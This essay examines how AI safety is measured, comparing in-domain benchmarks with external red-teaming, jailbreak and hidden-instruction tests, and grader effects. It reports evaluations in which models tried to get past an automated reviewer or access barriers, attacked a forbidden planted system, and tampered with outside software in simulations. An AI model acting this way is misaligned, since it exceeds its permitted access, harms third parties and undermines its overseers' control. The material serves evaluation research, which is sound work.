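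Keeping the official prompts secret is a good defence against memorisation. It also helps to detect whether a model has memorised the practice prompts, because such a model would do much better on them than on the official ones. Secrecy offers less protection against other problems. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the public and private prompts come from the same pool, so a model that has learned the suppliers' habits will do well on both. The online practice test also gives a developer repeated chances to learn what the evaluator prefers. And a company that runs a model on its own servers could record the official prompts when testers send them, so each use makes a sealed set less secure.

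Replacing prompts regularly helps with this last problem. MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) describes quality measures that detect stale prompts, a reserve of new ones to replace them, and checks that the whole set stays diverse enough to resist overfitting.

A developer with a single application can draw a fresh sample of its conversations in each round. It can then measure overfitting by running the old and new models on both the original set and the fresh one. If the new model's rate is seven points lower than the old model's on the original set but only four points lower on the fresh set, the overfitting is three points. The developer needs the old model's results because the fresh conversations may be harder or easier than the original ones, which would affect both models.

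Small samples make this check unreliable. In the 50-checkpoint example, the winner's expected score is 2.8% on the original prompts and 5% on fresh ones. With 500 prompts in each set, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points. A typical result would therefore fall just short of statistical significance, and the developer might mistakenly conclude that nothing was wrong.

Developers can also write a test after training has ended, as OpenAI did for two of GPT-6 Astra's alignment tests. One begins just after an automated reviewer has blocked the model's action, and the other after the model has met a barrier such as an access error. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the reviewer in 5% of runs and the barrier in 64%, while Astra's rates were 0% and 19%. Astra can't have learned these tests during training, so the improvement is better evidence than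 the same result on an old test. A model that recognises a test might still behave differently in real use.

### Splits by source and held-out attackers

A random split between training and test data doesn't guarantee that the test data is meaningfully new. A random split of AdvBench, for example, would leave many test prompts with near-copies in the training set. It is safer to put everything from the same writer, group of users, month or method of attack on one side of the split. The developer of a homework helper could train on conversations from some schools and test on conversations from others.

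OpenAI applies this idea to automated attackers. For GPT-6 Astra's fixed jailbreak tests, attacker models wrote prompts designed to defeat earlier GPT models. Half the prompts in each test came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. OpenAI also tested Astra in conversations where attackers could adapt their strategy to its answers. It used none of these attackers in training and describes them as "quite different" from the ones it trained against. Astra refused most of the fixed prompts and did better than earlier models in the adaptive conversations.

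The adaptive conversations are better evidence that the training generalises, because the fixed prompts put the older models at a disadvantage. An average over both halves of a fixed test can also hide a weakness. A model that resists every attack from the familiar attacker and 90% of those from the new one averages 95%, but the ten-point difference between the halves is a better measure of generalisation than the average.

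A held-out attacker is a more informative test the more it differs from the attackers used in training. OpenAI's held-out attackers came from its own exercises, and they may share the training attackers' assumptions about how people try to break a model. Holding out an attacker also means giving up the training data it would have produced. The developer could train on that data after the test, but it would then release a model it had not tested against an unfamiliar attacker.

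### When fitting the prompts is the aim

A developer might object that fitting a model to in-domain prompts is the purpose of training. A homework helper should become very good at answering students' questions, and it matters little if it gets no better at answering a stockbroker's. The training of Meta's character model supports this view. Nie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two models from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version of the model and the other on prompts from older versions. In a trial with real users, the model trained on recent prompts scored 10.6% higher on engagement depth and 1.6% higher on engagement breadth. A closer fit to current traffic could well improve safety too.

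The objection is a good defence of narrow improvements, but not of memorised prompts or lucky checkpoints, which do nothing for users. Whether it defends training on the same source as the test depends on the source. It is useful for a model to learn the habits of real students, but perhaps not a contractor's idea of them. The homework company can therefore train on as many student conversations as its users allow, as long as it tests the model on later conversations with other students.

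## In-domain benchmarks compared with external red-teaming

Premise 5 is that the benchmark covers users who deliberately seek harmful output, or that the claim excludes them. A fixed set of prompts covers such users poorly, because a determined person changes the request after each refusal. The models that Zheng and colleagues trained, for example, resisted nearly all of HarmBench's fixed requests but did much worse against a program that adapted its attacks. External red-teamers adapt too, so their results are better evidence about determined users, but much worse evidence about how often ordinary users get harmful replies.

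| | In-domain benchmark | External red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the prompts | The developer, often from users' conversations | Outside testers, within their instructions |
| Adaptation | Usually none | Testers change their approach after each reply |
| Denominator | Prompts or replies | Attempts, goals or whole campaigns |
| What a failure proves | The model can break the policy on that prompt | A determined user can get harmful output |
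| What a clean result proves | An upper limit on the violation rate, if the prompts are a random sample of traffic | These testers didn't succeed with this much time and access |
| Repeatability | High, apart from randomness in the replies and the grader | Low, because people learn, tire and move on |
| Cost | Mostly in building the set | High for every new model |

Some tests can be repeated like a benchmark but also adapt to the model's replies, as red-teaming does. OpenAI tests replies about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm with simulated users, whose next message depends on what the model has just written. The company can rerun this test on each new model. Automated attackers also combine these features, but they can take a lot of computation. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red-teaming of GPT-6 Astra took the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre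 chip, counting only the model under attack and not the models attacking it. Human red-teaming takes skilled people's time instead, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) adds that people may test inconsistently and overlook some lines of attack.

### What a failure and a clean result prove

If one red-teamer gets a model to give usable instructions for a weapon, the claim that it never does so is false, however many other attempts failed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this use of red-teaming as a type of "existence proof". Such a proof doesn't require representative prompts or even a count of the attempts.

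A failure is much weaker evidence about how often violations happen, and it can even count in a model's favour. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a benchmark of 520 prompts and two possible violation rates, 1% and 0.5%. The expected number of violations is about five at the higher rate and two or three at the lower. Exactly one violation is nearly seven times as likely at the lower rate, so a tester who finds just one should become more confident that the model has the lower rate.

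A clean result from red-teamers is harder to interpret than a clean benchmark, because a campaign of a hundred messages isn't a hundred independent trials. Each message depends on the last reply, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. How much that trial is worth depends on how often the same testers would succeed against other models. Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign breaks an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it breaks an acceptably safe one. A campaign that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

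(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

If red-teamers break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones, a campaign that finds no violations cuts the odds that a model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a violation for the same reduction, if unsafe models break the policy on one prompt in 1,000 and safe ones on one in 2,000. But if the red-teamers also break 85% of acceptably safe models, a clean campaign reduces the odds by only a third, and five of them together are weaker evidence than one in the first case.

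These probabilities are invented to illustrate the formula. To estimate q₁, testers must attack a model they know to be unsafe, which Kaur calls a positive control. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never publish how often testers succeed against them.

Four private organisations red-teamed GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, an attack had to unlock prohibited help and leave the model capable enough to give it. OpenAI told the testers which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt, so their failure is more reassuring than the same failure by people using the ordinary product. But OpenAI doesn't report how long the testers worked or how they fared against a weaker model, so readers can't tell how reassuring their failure is.

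### Comparing attack success rates

Red-teamers often summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a violation. This rate does not measure the prevalence of violations in real use, because it leaves out how often users attack. Suppose testers succeed in 30% of attempts, and one conversation in 100,000 contains a similar attempt by a user of similar skill. These attacks would cause three violations per million conversations. If attempts became ten times as common, violations would too, but the attack success rate would stay at 30%.

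Attack success rates are also hard to compare. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison is meaningful only if both rates estimate the same kind of quantity and both measurements are valid. They re-examined a study in which a new attack method succeeded on 89% of requests and an established one on 31%, against the same Llama 2 model. The new method generated 392 replies to each request and picked the most promising, while the established method generated only one. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the two rates are little evidence about which method is better.

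Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 plain requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, without any attack method, and got at least one successful reply to 83% of them. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attack methods had scored 88% on the same model with about as many tries. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different graders, but it suggests that much of the apparent power of some attacks comes from the number of attempts.

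The choice of requests can also inflate the attack success rate. Those 160 requests were supposed to break the usage policies of large AI companies, but one is about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be acceptable in two. A model that answered all ten would have an attack success rate of 100% in this category, even if few of its answers violated the policy.

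Changing the grader can reverse a comparison between models. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) used one attack method to send 520 harmful requests to each of two Llama models, then scored the same replies with eight automated graders. A human annotator had judged the attack successful in 4.2% of replies from Llama 2 and 5.0% from Llama 3, a difference that could easily be chance.

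| Grader | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed most of the successful attacks on Llama 3, nearly all of them fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged many of Llama 3's refusals because they mentioned bombs or other weapons. A researcher could have concluded that Llama 3 was the more robust model by using only the HarmBench classifier, or the less robust one by using only OpenAI Moderation. The other six graders scored the two models within a percentage point of each other.

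The human labels came from a single person, so they are not a reliable standard either. But with all eight graders, a second attack method's measured success rate was at least 58 percentage points higher than the first's. Large differences can hold across graders, even though differences of a few points often won't.

Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the grader. A reader of such a paper may have to look up the grader's instructions to learn what counted as a successful attack.

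Even the testers' instructions affect the result. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote instructions from five real red-teaming exercises for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. A language model followed each of the 45 versions to attack five open models, for 22,500 attacks in total. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named the harm very broadly or very precisely than when they used the middle level of detail. Success rates were higher for instructions with examples and lower for those with explicit definitions of harm. People might respond differently from the attacking model, but two exercises that used different instructions would be hard to compare even if everything else matched.

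### Tests of GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor

OpenAI and several outside organisations tested both GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so their methods can be compared on the same two models. The table shows some of the results that OpenAI published. SecureBio is a non-profit that studies biological risks, and Gray Swan is a company that tests AI systems against attacks. Higher is better in every row except the last.

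| Test | Run by | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed jailbreak prompts on high-risk biology: refused | OpenAI | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Fixed jailbreak prompts on cyberattacks: refused | OpenAI | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Severe biology requests: safe replies | OpenAI | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Harmless biology requests: not wrongly refused | OpenAI | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| Biology requests that should be refused: refused | SecureBio | 66.2% | 82.9% |
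| Harmless biology requests: allowed | SecureBio | 99% | 95.3% |
| Instructions hidden in material the model reads: at least one success in 15 attempts | Gray Swan | 27.0% | 8.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol replied safely to 94.3% of severe biology requests, which OpenAI took from synthetic data, production traffic and red-teaming. It refused only 5.8% of the high-risk jailbreak prompts, but automated attackers wrote those specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so Sol was bound to do badly on them. Both numbers can be accurate, but the 94.3% would have been a very poor guide to how Sol by itself would respond to a skilled attacker.

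The 5.8% would be just as misleading about the finished product, because OpenAI ran the jailbreak prompts on the model alone, without the safeguards that surround it in ChatGPT. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test of four companies' safeguards under identical conditions, which estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 held, while breaking those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each. This kind of estimate accounts for the attacker's budget, which an attack success rate often leaves out. It still depends on the testers' skill, and one team may break a product that another could not. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI Security Institute,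 which tests advanced AI for the government, found some way past the safeguards of every system it had tested over two years.

SecureBio and OpenAI both found that Astra handled dangerous biology requests better than Sol and refused slightly more harmless ones. But Astra scored much lower on dangerous requests in SecureBio's test than in OpenAI's. It refused only 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should, even though SecureBio tested it with safeguards on, which should make it refuse more. The most likely reason is that SecureBio and OpenAI have different thresholds for what a model should refuse. SecureBio also found, when it tested Sol, that the replies it counted as failures varied widely in how dangerous they were.

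The results on hidden instructions differ more. In OpenAI's automated test, the share of attacks that the model withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures became about 18 times rarer. Gray Swan's failure rate fell only about threefold. OpenAI averaged over single attacks, while Gray Swan counted a failure if any of 15 attempts succeeded. If every attempt were equally likely to succeed, this difference would explain little of the gap, because Gray Swan's figures would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, a 3.5-fold fall. OpenAI trains its models against an automated red-teaming agent and uses the same family of attackers in its test, so some of the 18-fold improvement may be specific to those attackers. The two tests also used different scenarios, which could explain the gap without any overfitting.

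Astra also did better than earlier models in OpenAI's conversations with adaptive attackers. OpenAI reports these results by number of attempts, and a model passes at n attempts only if it withstands all n. A model with an independent 99% chance of withstanding each attack would withstand 100 attacks in a row only 37% of the time.

### A disagreement over unsanctioned attacks

Internal and external test results for Astra differ most on what the model does on its own initiative. These tests go beyond premise 5 because no user asks for anything forbidden, but they show what an outside team can add. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking challenges and planted a second system nearby that the models were not supposed to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the planted system in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did.

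The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports the opposite ranking for a similar behaviour. The institute also gave the models hacking challenges, but in a simulation where they seemed to have been given internet access by mistake. It measured how often they attacked outsiders, for example by tampering with software that other people rely on. Astra did this more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

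The task's wording had a large effect. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 simulations when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In separate simulations, the institute found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research without being told to.

Neither result estimates how Astra behaves in deployment. The institute turned off the filters designed to block such attacks, and language models simulated everything outside Astra. Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that its surroundings were simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's behavior. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the target is fake, the finding is much less worrying. OpenAI had warned that its test covers only two planted services and that a rate of zero doesn't show that Astra would respect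 every boundary. This caution was justified, because OpenAI's test by itself made Astra look better than Sol at leaving forbidden targets alone, but Astra was worse in the institute's simulations.

### An unexpected agreement between WildChat and Petri

Stress tests and ordinary conversations sometimes give nearly the same ranking, as Sheahan and Carroll found when they compared their WildChat ranking with published results from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool. Petri generates artificial multi-turn conversations, rather than using a human red team, to provoke serious misbehaviour such as deceiving users or evading oversight. WildChat contains ordinary conversations, about 3% of which consist only of a greeting.

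Eleven models appeared in both sets of results. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97 and placed the same model higher in 53 of the 55 pairs. The researchers had to infer the names of some models in the Petri results from their release dates, so a few could be wrong.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between the two methods, and don't know which is right. WildChat may measure a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also governs what models do when the stakes are high. If so, an evaluator could learn a good deal about rare and serious failures from inexpensive, ordinary prompts. The more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall score depends heavily on common faults, such as complying too readily, making things up or following instructions badly. Both methods would then be measuring general quality, and an evaluator could learn little from their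 agreement about serious misbehaviour.

Release dates may also have contributed to the agreement between the rankings. Both sets of scores show a similar trend over time, and any two measures that improve with each generation of models will rank newer models above older ones. A stronger test would compare models released at about the same time, or compare rankings on one serious behaviour instead of an overall score.

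The AI Security Institute's simulations are a reason to prefer the cautious explanation. The institute also used Petri, but tested for only one kind of misconduct. Its ranking of Astra and Sol contradicted OpenAI's more general finding that Astra is better aligned. This is only one pair of models, and neither was among Sheahan and Carroll's eleven. Still, developers shouldn't assume that a model with a better overall score is safer in every respect that matters to their application.

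### What red-teamers miss

Red-teamers find only what their skills allow them to recognise. Wan and colleagues noticed this when labelling replies. An annotator who can program can judge whether harmful code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. Language also limits what red-teamers find. A team that spoke only English would have learned nothing about three of the four languages in which Microsoft's red team tested Phi-3.5-MoE. People may also avoid attacks they find distasteful, as participants in the finance exercises did.

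Red-teamers' time and access vary widely. In the 228 exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, testers had between thirty minutes and two weeks. Apollo Research had three days with Astra, but had full-speed access with visible reasoning for only two of them. It also couldn't see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5.

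Many accounts of red-teaming also omit how much effort the testers made. Finding three jailbreaks in 30 attempts is different from finding three in 30,000, but informal testers may not keep count. Feffer and colleagues found that some published accounts didn't describe the testers' instructions, and others withheld them to prevent misuse. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that the field has no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria for red-teaming, which has led some researchers to worry that it can be more for show than for reducing risk.

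For an in-domain claim, the most important gap in red-teaming is harm to users who aren't attacking the model. A count of successful attacks does not include a student who asks a homework helper for encouragement and gets flattery, or a patient who asks an innocent question and is told a dangerous dose. The data from Hu and colleagues showed that harmless prompts can get harmful replies, but a red-teamer looking for ways around a refusal is unlikely to send such prompts, because the model has no reason to refuse them.

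Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries from real users. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the real queries. This difference may not be a fault, since the prompts are meant to imitate attackers. But Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so outsiders can't easily check how well the prompts imitate them.

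### Independence and breadth

External red-teaming can have a very narrow scope. Gray Swan tested Astra only for susceptibility to hidden instructions, and SecureBio tested only biology. The AI Security Institute cautions that its evaluations covered a small range of undesired behaviours. If a company hires outsiders to test whether its model helps with cyberattacks, a report that finds no problems is no evidence about how the model responds to suicidal users.

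An inside team can search more widely and with better access. OpenAI's automated red-teaming had access to Astra's private reasoning and the internal rules for its safeguards, which the public product doesn't expose. It found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop software exploits, while the four outside organisations reported none that met OpenAI's criteria. These results may not be directly comparable, because the jailbreaks OpenAI found might not have met the same criteria, and OpenAI might have fixed them before the outside organisations began testing.

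Independent testers have less to gain from a good result, and they don't share all the developer's assumptions about what could go wrong. The AI Security Institute built its simulations around incidents in which models had attacked real software projects, and this led it to a weakness that OpenAI's planted systems had not revealed. A company could combine the benefits of access and independence by giving outsiders the access its own team has and letting them choose some of the targets. Readers of the results should look for a list of the harms the testers tried to produce, because the label "external" doesn't show what was tested.

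### Using each method to improve the other

Benchmark results can help red-teamers decide where to focus. If a category has many violations, the developer can often start fixing the problem without more attacks. When every model scores 100% in a category, the models may be safe there or the prompts may be too easy, and a few days of red-teaming can help determine which. Production conversations also give testers realistic starting points. For example, they could begin with a student's question to a homework helper and see how few further messages it takes to get a harmful reply.

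Red-teamers, in turn, can find kinds of harm that the benchmark lacks, which helps with premise 2. Suppose a red-teamer discovers that the homework helper gives dangerous dieting advice when a student mentions an upcoming wrestling match. The developer can write 200 varied prompts about sport and weight to test how general the failure is, then search a random sample of real conversations for similar prompts to estimate how many students it affects. The red-teamer's single success doesn't show how general or common the failure is, but without it the developer would not have known to check.

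This works best if the outside testing continues between releases. OpenAI describes the AI Security Institute's red-teaming of the biological safeguards in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as an ongoing collaboration not tied to any one launch. The company says it also used lessons from such partnerships in its later safeguards for agents.

A benchmark item made from a red-team finding records the words that worked against one model on one day, but it can't try something else when those words fail, as a tester would. A new model may refuse the recorded prompt and still comply with the tester's next attempt. Gray Swan's test of Astra has this weakness, since its 1,810 attacks came from competitions held earlier in 2026 and attackers couldn't adapt them to Astra's replies. The low success rate is good evidence that Astra resists those attacks, but weaker evidence about what the same attackers could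 do if they targeted Astra directly.

The record of failed attempts is usually lost too. If a tester succeeded once in 500 tries, the benchmark will contain only that success.

OpenAI's tests of Astra show why rerunning old attacks isn't enough. When the company reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, it found no material regressions, but it still found more jailbreaks when it searched for new methods. A developer can partly address this gap by also running the same automated red-teamer, with the same budget, on each new model and periodically inviting testers who have never seen the old attacks.
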